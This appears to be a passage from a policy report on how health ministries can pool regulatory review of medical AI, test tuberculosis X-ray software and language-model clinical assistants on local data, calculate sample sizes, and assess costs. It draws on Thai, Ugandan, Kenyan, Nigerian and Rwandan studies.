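Governments have good reasons to be wary of regional bodies. Voters hold their own health minister, not an expert committee in another country, responsible for a harmful product. Larger members may set priorities that suit their own patients, and national regulators may lose fee income they need. Ismail and colleagues write that such concerns shaped the African treaty, and that leaving decisions to each country was critical to its ratification.

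The agency replies that it does not take over national powers. In The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026), Darko writes that strong national regulators are the agency's scientific backbone and that its advice to manufacturers is not binding. Darko also argues that countries without a strong shared system depend on foreign rules not designed for Africa.

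The reply is legally convincing, but delays will persist if countries keep every decision. In East Africa, the long waits for registration began after the experts had agreed. A regional listing can also put pressure on a government without binding it. Vendors will cite the listing in sales meetings, and an official who wants to refuse the product will have to explain why the continent's experts were wrong.

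Small countries can also gain bargaining power by acting together. A company can easily ignore a demand for HIV results from Burundi, which had three reviewers and 12 million people. It would be harder to ignore the same demand from all the East African regulators, whose countries have nearly 200 million people in total. Michel Sidibé, the African Union's special envoy for the African Medicines Agency, makes a similar argument about negotiating with pharmaceutical suppliers.

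A government can protect its most important powers by writing two conditions into any pooling agreement. The first should let it refuse a recommended product within a fixed period, giving its reasons in public so that neighbours with similar patients learn of the problem. The second should let it suspend a product immediately, without waiting for the group to meet.

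## Testing the product on local data before buying

A joint review can show a small country whether a product deserves consideration, but not how it will perform on the country's own patients and machines. The ministry needs a local test to measure how the finished product performs on data from the country that will use it, without giving the vendor access to that data. LungSort's approval depends on such a test supporting the company's threshold before the vans start work.

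### Eight steps

1. Define the use in a sentence or two. For LungSort it might be: "People aged 18 and over who visit a van have an X-ray on the portable machine, and the clinical officer asks everyone above the threshold for sputum." Anyone who fits the sentence belongs in the test, however awkward the case.
2. Collect cases as they come. The team should take every eligible person over a set period, including people with scarred lungs, because any software looks good on textbook cases and healthy volunteers. An ethics committee has to agree first, and WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* includes a model study plan that a tuberculosis programme can adapt and submit.
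3. Fix the correct answers before anyone sees a score. For tuberculosis, this means a sputum test for everyone in the study, even people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray. The laboratory staff should not know the scores.
4. Keep the data from the vendor. Software that runs on a laptop can stay inside the ministry. If it runs only on the company's server, the ministry can send images without names or diagnoses. It should also hold some images back, since the company could train its next version on any it has received.
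5. Set the pass mark and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. A ready-made starting point is WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), whose minimum for a test used as the only screening step is 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. The laboratory sets another limit. In the Manila screening project that Carnimeo, Min and colleagues describe, it could take 30 samples a day and the X-ray van saw up to 87 people, so the software could refer at most 35 percent of them.
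6. Run the version on offer, once, on all the images. Images that the software rejects count too, because the van crew will have to decide what to do with those patients.
7. Choose the threshold on one part of the images and check it on the rest.
8. Report the results by subgroup, with the number of people in each. For the vans, the groups that matter most are people with HIV and people who have had tuberculosis before. A doctor should also look at the X-rays of everyone the software missed.

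### Thailand's test of CAD4TB

Thailand's radiologists completed a test of this kind in September 2025, after the health ministry's tuberculosis division submitted version 7 of CAD4TB to them. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) gives sensitivity and specificity at every threshold from 1 to 100, so officials elsewhere can redo the calculations for their own country.

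The testers drew 1,012 digital X-rays at random from a pool of 1,100 from four hospitals in different regions and the tuberculosis division. All patients were 15 or older. Three radiologists read each image independently and, by majority, labelled 585 images as active or possible tuberculosis and 427 as neither. Any two readers agreed about tuberculosis on 93 percent of images.

CAD4TB gives each image a score from 0 to 100, and its maker recommends a threshold of 60. The college found that a threshold of 46 gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity on these images.

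| Threshold | Tuberculosis found (of 585) | False alarms (of 427) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the maker's) | 494 | 18 | 84.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| 46 (best on these images) | 550 | 38 | 94.0% | 91.1% | 93.5% |

In the test set, lowering the threshold found 56 more cases and caused 20 more false alarms. Deciding whether to lower it looks much harder when the software is used outside the test set.

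### The same figures among 100,000 people

In the Thai test, 58 percent of the images showed tuberculosis. In a general screening campaign, perhaps 1 percent of people have it. Positive predictive value falls accordingly, and a formula shows how far. Prevalence in it is the share of the people tested who have the disease:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

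At a threshold of 60, the product correctly flagged 494 of the 585 people with the condition (a sensitivity of 0.844) and wrongly flagged 18 of the 427 healthy people (a false alarm rate, or 1 − specificity, of 0.042). More than 96 percent of the people it flagged in the test therefore had the condition. At a prevalence of 1 percent, about 17 percent of those flagged would have it (0.0084 ÷ (0.0084 + 0.0417)).

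| Per 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have tuberculosis | Threshold 60 | Threshold 46 |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis found | 844 | 940 |
| People with tuberculosis missed | 156 | 60 |
| False alarms | 4,173 | 8,810 |
| Sputum tests needed | 5,017 | 9,750 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 10% |

The lower threshold, 46, finds 96 more people with tuberculosis and adds 4,637 false alarms, or 48 for each extra case. If a sputum test cost $10, each extra case would cost nearly $500 in tests. Many programmes would pay that, since a person with untreated tuberculosis can infect others. In a clinic where 15 percent of patients have the disease, the same change adds only about three false alarms per extra case, so the argument for the lower threshold is much stronger.

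A shortage of tests can reverse the choice of threshold. Suppose the laboratory has supplies for 6,000 sputum tests. At a threshold of 60, the vans can screen all 100,000 people and find 844 with tuberculosis. At the more sensitive threshold of 46, the supplies run out after about 62,000 people, and the vans find about 580.

The method that produced 46 ignores all of this because it adds sensitivity to specificity, giving one percentage point of each the same weight. Among these 100,000 people, a point of sensitivity represents 10 people with tuberculosis, while a point of specificity represents 990 people without it. The college recognises the problem in its advice on use, which suggests thresholds of roughly 40 to 50 for mass screening, about 60 for sorting patients in clinics, and 71 or more where tuberculosis is very rare or tests are scarce. At 71, the software would find about 740 of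 the 1,000 cases and raise about 1,850 false alarms.

### Why the Thai figures may not hold elsewhere

The college chose the threshold of 46 and measured its performance on the same images, which makes the result look better than it should. It says nobody should treat 46 as a validated setting for clinics. The bias is probably small, because the college had a thousand images and only one number to choose. A tester can remove it by choosing the threshold on half the images and measuring performance on the other half.

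A bigger weakness is that the college checked the software against radiologists' readings instead of laboratory results. As in the Vietnamese test of Genki, the software's result counted as correct when it missed a case that the readers had also missed. It also counted as correct when the software mistook old scars for tuberculosis, if two of the three readers had made the same mistake. The college measured how often CAD4TB agrees with Thai radiologists, so its finding that the software can meet WHO's targets for screening tests is weaker than it sounds.

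The Manila project used the same version of CAD4TB and confirmed its cases with sputum tests. Of the 340 confirmed cases who scored 28 or more, a threshold of 60 would have missed 88, or 26 percent, compared with 16 percent in the Thai test. The real share was probably higher, because the project did not test most people who scored below 28. Based on the Thai figures, a threshold of 28 should have flagged about 24 of every 100 people screened in Manila, but it flagged 33, so an official who relied on those figures would have ordered too few sputum tests. Differences in the patients, the X-ray machines or the Thai way of deciding who was ill could each explain the gap.

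Even with laboratory testing, estimates of a product's sensitivity can mislead, because programmes rarely test people with low scores. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, report on 52,835 people in Uganda whose X-rays qXR, another product, analysed. The team asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it had to assume how many of the 43,886 people with lower scores had tuberculosis. Changing that assumption from one in a thousand to three in a thousand lowered the estimated sensitivity of a 0.1 threshold from 90 percent to 74 percent.

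A ministry can replace the guess by testing a random sample of low scorers for tuberculosis, but the sample has to be large. Finding no cases among 1,000 of them would only just rule out a rate of three in a thousand among low scorers.

The Thai testers also left out people with HIV, people with certain other lung infections, and poor-quality images, and most of the X-rays came from hospitals. The college acknowledges that its results may not hold where HIV is common. These choices are defensible for a test of typical Thai patients. In LungSort's country, however, the same exclusions would remove a third of the tuberculosis patients, including the group that most worried the European reviewers. They would also remove the faint images that the portable machine produces when its battery is low.

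Software that performs worse in some groups could in principle use a separate threshold for each group. In Uganda, the score at which 2 percent of people had tuberculosis was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. But when Sung and colleagues used four thresholds, by age and sex, instead of one, sensitivity rose only from 75.0 to 76.9 percent at the same specificity. A clinical officer with two days of training could easily lose that gain by reading the wrong line of a chart. Separate results for each group are still useful because they show for which groups the software should not replace a doctor.

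### How many people the test needs

In an annex to its 2024 draft specification for tuberculosis software, WHO calculated sample sizes for a study meant to show that the software is not unacceptably worse than human readers. The readers and the software assess the same people, and a laboratory test determines who has tuberculosis.

The study's designers have to supply the readers' sensitivity (say 80 percent), the margin, which is the smallest shortfall they would refuse to accept (say 10 percentage points), and the shortfall they expect (say 1 point). With these values, the study needs 364 people with confirmed tuberculosis to have a 90 percent chance of showing that the software's sensitivity is within the margin. Under the same assumptions, it needs 364 people without tuberculosis to test specificity.

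The number of cases a study needs depends on the gap between the expected shortfall and the margin, which is the shortfall that would lead the buyer to refuse the product. If the expected shortfall is 1 point and the margin is 10, the gap is 9 points. WHO's draft describes an expected shortfall of 5 points as more realistic, because thresholds shift in real use. That narrows the gap to 5 points and roughly triples the number of cases needed.

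| Expected shortfall | Confirmed cases needed | People to recruit where 5% have tuberculosis | Where 2% have it | Where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 364 | 8,480 | 20,700 | 41,400 |
| 5 points | 1,102 | 24,040 | 59,600 | 119,200 |

The numbers on the right are large because they assume the ministry looks for cases in the general population. If 1 percent of people have tuberculosis, a sample of 41,400 should include about 414 cases, slightly more than needed in case the disease is rarer than expected. A ministry can make the study affordable by instead using 364 known patients from clinics and 364 people whose sputum tests were negative. But patients already in clinics tend to be sicker, with more obvious X-rays, than those a van would find in a village, so the software will probably look better than it is.

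The 364 also covers only one group of patients. To learn as much about people with HIV, the study needs 364 tuberculosis patients who have HIV. A third of tuberculosis patients in LungSort's country have HIV, so the team must find about 1,100 tuberculosis patients unless it recruits at HIV clinics.

Mateen and colleagues object to how WHO calculated the number of cases in its final specification of 2025. They argue that WHO confused methods for testing medicines with those for testing a model on new data, and they point instead to work by Riley and others. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers decide how precisely they need to know a model's performance, then calculate how many people that requires. They reject rules of thumb such as 100 people with the disease and 100 without. In their main example, a model that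 predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, the study needed 949 people, 408 of whom deteriorated.

Much of that method concerns models whose output is a probability. If such a model gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill, and checking this takes a lot of data. Tuberculosis software gives a score, and a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of disease, so this part of the critics' alternative does not fit the product that WHO was writing about. The part that does fit is in Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, who give a formula for sensitivity at a chosen threshold:

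People needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (SE² × prevalence)

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the result might vary by chance. Whittle and colleagues suggest a plausible range no more than 10 points wide, or about 5 points either side of the result, which means an SE of 0.0255. If the software's sensitivity is 80 percent, the study needs 0.16 ÷ 0.00065, or about 246 people with tuberculosis. Dividing by a prevalence of 0.01 gives about 24,600 people to recruit from the general population. This is well under WHO's 41,400 but still a large campaign.

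The number of cases needed depends on the product's true sensitivity, which nobody knows before the test. It is 139 if the sensitivity is 90 percent and 323 if it is 70 percent. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that assume a single value, because earlier studies are limited in size and leave real uncertainty about it. They propose including that uncertainty in the calculation. A ministry without a statistician can use a cruder method, which is to calculate the number of cases for a good, a middling and a poor result, then recruit for the largest number it can afford.

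The choice of method depends on what the software would replace. Where radiologists already read the X-rays, the ministry wants to know that patients will be no worse off, and WHO's comparison tests this. LungSort would be used in villages where no one reads X-rays, so the ministry mainly needs to know how many cases the vans will find and how many sputum tests to order. The calculation by Whittle and colleagues is better suited to this and needs fewer people.

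### Cheaper ways to get part of the answer

Few ministries can afford to collect hundreds of new confirmed cases for every product a vendor offers. The Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* lists four ways to choose a threshold, from a full research study down to "set and forget". WHO's toolkit also lets programmes use data they already have. It is written for countries that have already decided to use the software, so it gives a method for choosing a threshold but no rule for rejecting a product.

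| Option | What it needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New study with a sputum test for everyone | Hundreds of confirmed cases and months of work | Accuracy in the intended use | Whether staff will act on the scores |
| Archived images | Old X-rays with laboratory results attached | Accuracy in the country's past patients | Performance on a new X-ray machine |
| Silent running | The software installed beside current care for some weeks | Daily referrals, rejected images, lost connections | Cases that both staff and software miss |
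| Borrowed data | An agreement with a neighbour or a shared platform | Which products to rule out | The right local threshold |

Archived images are usually the best value. A national tuberculosis survey may have left thousands of X-rays with sputum results, and the software can score them in days. But surveys often tested sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, which leaves some low scorers untested, as in Uganda. The ministry should also ask whether any research group has shared the images, because the vendor may have trained its software on them.

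Even images without laboratory results are useful for planning. Before the Manila project started using CAD4TB, its staff ran the software on 641 X-rays from the previous five months of screening. Radiologists had sent 224 of those people for a sputum test, so staff found the 224th highest score, which was 27, and set the first threshold slightly below it to miss fewer cases. This required no new patients or sputum tests, but it did not show whether the software would refer the right people.

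In silent running, the software scores each new X-ray as the patient arrives, but the staff treating the patient do not see the score and carry on as before. After a month or two, the ministry compares the software's scores with what the staff did. This is the only cheap option that tests the product with the real machine, battery and mobile signal. On LungSort's routes, it would quickly show how many scores arrive after the patient has gone home.

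If the software gives a high score to someone the staff have cleared, withholding that result for the sake of the study could leave a person with tuberculosis untreated. The plan should name a doctor who reviews these cases every evening and calls people back where necessary. Giving them sputum tests also improves the evidence, because their true diagnosis would otherwise be unknown. The team cannot estimate how many cases both staff and software miss unless it also tests a random sample of the people both have cleared.

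Borrowed data cost least. A country can start with results from a neighbour whose patients and machines resemble its own, or from a shared platform such as FIND's. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating how precisely an existing dataset can measure performance before paying for it. If a neighbour offers X-rays from 60 tuberculosis patients with HIV, and the software's sensitivity in that group is around 80 percent, the margin of error will be about 10 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reject a very bad product but not to choose between two decent ones. Riley and colleagues also suggest pooling datasets from several sources, which suits countries that already review products together.

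For LungSort, the officers could reasonably combine these methods. They would first use a neighbour's results to decide whether the product is worth further effort, then run it on archived X-rays from the national survey, and finally run it silently in two vans for six weeks, with sputum tests for everyone who agrees. If the vans' results differ sharply from those on the archived images, the portable machine is the likely cause, and the company should explain the difference before the ministry signs anything.

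### Whether to buy at all: health technology assessment

A product can pass a local test and still be a poor use of money. Health technology assessment is a structured review that compares a technology's benefits, costs and practical consequences with those of a country's current care. It draws mostly on published evidence, so it costs less than a new study and can be done before one.

In 2024, Malaysia's Ministry of Health assessed tuberculosis X-ray software at the request of its head of tuberculosis and leprosy control. The reviewers examined whether the software is accurate, reduces deaths and is cost-effective, as well as its social, ethical and operational effects. They found 197 titles and kept nine studies, and Malaysia is not among the countries they list for those studies. They concluded that the software is as accurate as experienced radiologists and sometimes more accurate.

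The reviewers then modelled the costs. Each tuberculosis case found cost 1,823 ringgit with human readers and 1,484 with software, and each extra case found by switching to software cost 1,294. They compared this last figure with a limit of one to three times the country's GDP per person and judged the software cost-effective. They recommended it for finding cases in high-risk groups, and advised the ministry to check technical specifications, compatibility and regulatory requirements before buying.

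An official reading such a review should check the arithmetic. If the three cost figures use the same definitions, they can all be true only if the software finds about 2.8 times as many cases as human readers. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' own conclusion that the two are about equally accurate. The figures may rest on an assumption that software lets the country screen many more people, which would be reasonable but is a very different claim. The reviewers also named a "superior safety profile" as the software's biggest advantage, though they found no studies of harm from it, and safety data seldom include people whom the software wrongly sends home.

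The review is still a good example for a ministry with more economists than radiologists. It covers questions that accuracy studies don't and includes comparisons from elsewhere. In one, a study of expanding tuberculosis diagnosis in Pakistan, software would add between $2.65 million and $19.23 million to the cost, depending on the product, while human readers would add $23.97 million. The choice of product affected the cost more than the choice to automate, since the gap between the cheapest and most expensive software was more than three times the gap between the most expensive software and human readers.

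The Malaysian reviewers found that their result depended mainly on costs and on the sensitivity of both the software and the human readers. A ministry that has run a local test can use its own figure for the software's sensitivity instead of the published one. It can also measure the readers' sensitivity at almost no extra cost by having a few clinical officers read the same X-rays during the test, without seeing the software's scores.

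## Language-model tools that come without a device approval

X-ray software does one task and produces a score that officials can check against a sputum test. Companies and donors now also offer ministries assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that write an answer to whatever the user types. A nurse can ask the same assistant about a baby's rash and then about an adult's insulin, so officials can't test it the way they would test X-ray software. Often, no regulator has reviewed it either.

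### Why the earlier steps break down

AI Consult is a useful example because researchers have studied it in routine care three times. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the assistant into its electronic patient records. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients. As an officer types, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to a model owned by OpenAI. The reply is green for no concerns, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

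| | Tuberculosis X-ray software | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Signs of one disease on a chest X-ray | Almost any complaint in almost any patient |
| Output | A score, compared with a threshold | Written advice, which may vary when staff repeat a question |
| Version | A numbered release | Changes whenever OpenAI updates the model or Penda edits its instructions |
| Regulator | Several products have a CE mark | Kenya's device regulator ruled that it fell outside its remit |
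| Supplier | Usually one company | A record-system company, Penda and OpenAI |

The model version is hard to identify even in published research. The report of a 2025 randomised trial of AI Consult lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise.

A foreign approval is unlikely to fill the gap. The American exemption for decision support software depends on a professional being able to check the basis for its advice. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models fail this condition because a model's explanation of its advice is only more generated text, and its citations may be invented or irrelevant. In Xu's hypothetical case, an assistant recommends the full dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old who meets every criterion for the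 lower dose, and cites a guideline that doesn't exist.

Responsibility is also unclear. If a ministry licensed AI Consult, it would probably sign with Penda or the record-system company. OpenAI would supply the advice under a separate agreement that the ministry had never seen. Xu asks whether a hospital that rewrites a model's instructions, or adds its own documents, takes over legal responsibility from the maker. Penda rewrote the instructions to fit Kenyan guidelines, and most ministries would want to do the same.

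### What happened in the Kenyan clinics

In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice. Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases in 2024 and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged the advice harmful in 115 of them, or 7.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases is less than one in 3,000, so the two groups probably applied different standards. A ministry should not accept a company's audit of its own tool without an outside check.

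Officers followed 58 percent of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. The gap may have a fairly innocent explanation. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls, and that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, which gave the officer no reason to correct it.

In January 2025 Penda switched to a version that runs automatically and gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 doctors who rated a sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors did not know which officers had the tool.

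Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The raters found a treatment error in about 49 percent of visits with the tool and 57 percent without it. Those rates are surprisingly high, given that about 96 percent of the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later felt better. Fewer than 40 percent of patients answered, and among those who did, 3.8 percent with the tool and 4.3 percent without it did not feel better, a difference that could easily be chance. The raters also saw only the written notes, and the tool encourages officers to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

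Much of the effect depended on management. In the first month, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as officers who could not see them. Penda then fixed slow replies, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed officers how they ranked against colleagues. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent, compared with 40 percent in the other group. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4 percent in the first month, and a ministry that installs such a tool without coaching should expect a result closer to that.

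The strongest evidence is a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family doctors judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure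 were 23 percent lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly spread, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the tool's group and 24 to the other. The plausible range for the adjusted odds ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helps patients.

The trial also did not show that the tool is useless. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial started in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Rare benefits are even harder to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. A trial that measured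 hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, announced this result under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). A vendor could also lead with this result, so officials should ask what happened to the patients. Reviewers also judged 42 of 1,000 red warnings at least somewhat unsafe. Model use cost about four cents a patient, or $400,000 a year for a country with 10 million visits. Antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents a patient, but the four cents excludes software development, support and training.

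### A different result in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank working paper, describes a test of a similar idea at two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers with about three years' training wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. The researchers used the model "out of the box" because many clinics lack the records or staff to adapt one, according to *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025).

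Doctors at the clinics independently made plans for the same patients, and laboratories tested for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. Academic reviewers preferred the plans written with the model's help. The clinic doctors saw little or no improvement, and the tests did not detect significantly more disease. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

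This study is a reason for caution about the 2025 Penda study's main results, which also came from reviewers who never met the patients. But it was small and tested only one way of using a model, and Penda spent months fitting its tool to its clinics. Public clinics with weaker care might gain more than Penda's did, but only if they have the drugs and tests that the model recommends.

### Who brings these tools to ministries

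Language-model tools often reach governments through partnerships. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have a $50 million programme that starts in Rwanda, and Anthropic has an agreement with the Rwandan government that includes free credits. When a donor or the model's owner supplies the technology, the ministry may never have to justify a purchase. Before accepting the technology, the ministry should ask for a list of every company involved and a copy of each company's contract.

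Clinic networks also offer their own tools. Penda and its record-system supplier will negotiate commercial use of AI Consult with others. They also offer a working test copy for about three years from the trial's publication, for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A ministry could try its own cases on it before discussing a rollout.

Local organisations also adapt models, and may be the only ones to have tested the adapted versions. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, trained a maternal health assistant on more than 36,000 questions and answers. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, who work at HelpMum, had two Nigerian doctors score the assistant's answers to 100 questions. The assistant scored 4.9 percent better than the unadapted model, which suggests that the extra training helped but not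 that the advice is safe.

The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial, is helping to pay for the Rwandan programme, and is one of three funders of a new scheme for testing such tools. It announced the Rwandan programme five months before *Nature Medicine* published the trial. The foundation had no role in the trial's design or analysis, and the disappointing main result appeared in full. Still, a ministry needs advice from somebody whose work does not depend on the rollout going ahead.

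### The Evidence for AI in Health fund

In February 2026 the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome announced Evidence for AI in Health and said they would each give it $20 million. Gawel (2026) reports in *Can we all get on the same page with AI?* that it will support locally led evaluations in low- and middle-income countries, which will examine whether tools improve health, whether people accept them and whether they fit into existing services. At the launch, Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation urged donors to take "a reflective and slower approach".

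The $60 million is more than the $50 million committed to the programme that starts in Rwanda, but it has to cover many countries and kinds of tool. Trials large enough to measure an effect on deaths would use it up quickly. Results also take time. Those of the Kenyan trial appeared 11 months after the last patient enrolled. A ministry offered a free assistant could accept on condition that the donor pays for an independent evaluation, through this fund or another, and publishes the result whatever it is.

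### An assessment a ministry can afford

A ministry can learn a good deal by testing the assistant on questions from its own health workers before any patient is involved. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. In four Rwandan districts, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones, describing the patient, the background, their own assessment and what they had done. Nurses rejected about a fifth of the 7,143 recordings as incomplete or inaudible. Local doctors then scored a sample of answers from five models and from Rwandan clinicians on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

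At the Rwandan rates of pay, testing one assistant on 200 cases would cost about $4,000 if two doctors scored every answer. Adding answers from local doctors for comparison would raise the cost to nearly $9,000. These figures exclude phones, travel and training. The test questions should be in the language staff will use. In Kinyarwanda, the medical model Meditron produced unusable text, though the models that could answer scored only slightly lower than in English.

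The models outscored the clinicians in Rwanda. They also did so in Kenya, where *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used cases written by nurses. These results probably overstate the models' advantage. More than half of the Kenyan clinicians had under a year's experience, and all wrote their answers by hand without seeing the scoring criteria. In Rwanda, the doctors who scored the answers seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured replies.

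An assistant can also score well on average and still give an answer that could kill a patient. Before the test, the ministry's doctors should list the errors that will fail an assistant regardless of its overall score. The list might include a wrong dose for a child's weight, a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and advice to wait when a newborn has danger signs. The Penda reviews suggest some local sources of error. The model read "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

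If 200 answers contain no dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Testers should ask each question several times, because a model that gives the right dose four times may give the wrong one the fifth time.

The assistant can then move closer to patients in stages.

| Stage | What the ministry does | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Has local doctors score answers to local questions | A listed dangerous error, or scores below those of local clinicians |
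| Silent running | Feeds the tool real notes but hides its advice from staff | Replies that arrive too late, or a flood of false warnings |
| Supervised use | Gives the tool to half the staff in a few clinics, chosen by lot, while a senior clinician reviews a sample every week | Staff follow harmful advice, or ignore most warnings |
| Wider use | Adds districts one at a time and keeps reviewing samples | A pattern of harm, or a new model that has not passed the written cases |

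Real consultations are messier than written cases. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to address this in Rwanda by recording consultations between community health workers and patients and testing models on the transcripts.

As with X-ray software, when a language-model tool runs silently, a doctor needs to review the hidden warnings every day. Penda ran its tool silently for the comparison group in the 2025 study. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red warnings. An infant in the group with the tool also died, early in the rollout, when red warnings did not display reliably.

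The weekly sample has to stay small. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that having doctors check every answer would cost over $13 million a year if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, even at a tenth of the study's rate. Reusing the written cases is much cheaper, because when the model changes the ministry can run the same questions again and pay only for the scoring.

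### What public medical benchmarks add

Vendors often quote results on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of medical questions. Some are multiple-choice exams, while others, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, score written answers against criteria that doctors wrote. Governments can use benchmarks to rule out weak models cheaply before paying local doctors to score anything, and to check quickly whether a new version has got worse.

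Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a tool will work in a clinic. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), a study of queries in Nepali, points out that such evaluations often use only English and come from well-resourced settings. Multiple-choice questions supply the facts, while a nurse has to work out what to ask the patient. A model may also have been trained on the questions if they are public.

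A model's good score does not guarantee that the people using it will do well, either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on difficult written cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent. Speed matters too. OpenAI reports that its models' HealthBench performance doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. But Penda found that a fast reply was more useful to its officers than a better one that arrived after they had told the patient what to do.

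### Should WHO audit the models behind the tools?

Few regulators could examine a foundation model, the general-purpose model that such a tool runs on, even if its owner let them. Mateen and colleagues propose that WHO examine these models for all countries. The company would give WHO a confidential file on the model's design, training data and development. WHO would check these against good practice, verify the claimed performance and perhaps try to provoke dangerous answers. Once at least one country had also tested the model successfully, WHO could issue a digital certificate for that version. Other countries would then only need to show that it works for their own patients.

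The division of labour is sensible, because a small country can write and score 200 cases but cannot audit a training dataset. The first obstacle is companies' secrecy. Mateen and colleagues respond that makers of vaccine adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response, already share confidential files with regulators. But adjuvant makers have a strong reason to cooperate, since regulators will not approve a vaccine without knowing what is in it, whereas OpenAI can already sell its model to clinics without a certificate. Donors could change that by refusing to pay for tools built on uncertified models, much as they steer spending towards prequalified medicines.

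Frequent model changes are harder to deal with. The proposed certificate could carry a digital fingerprint of the model. A country that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can check the fingerprint, but if the model runs on the company's servers, as Penda's does, only the company can tell which version answered. The certificate would also cover just one part of the tool, since Penda can change the advice by editing the instructions it gives the model. And if certification waits for a local study, the company may replace the model before the certificate is issued.

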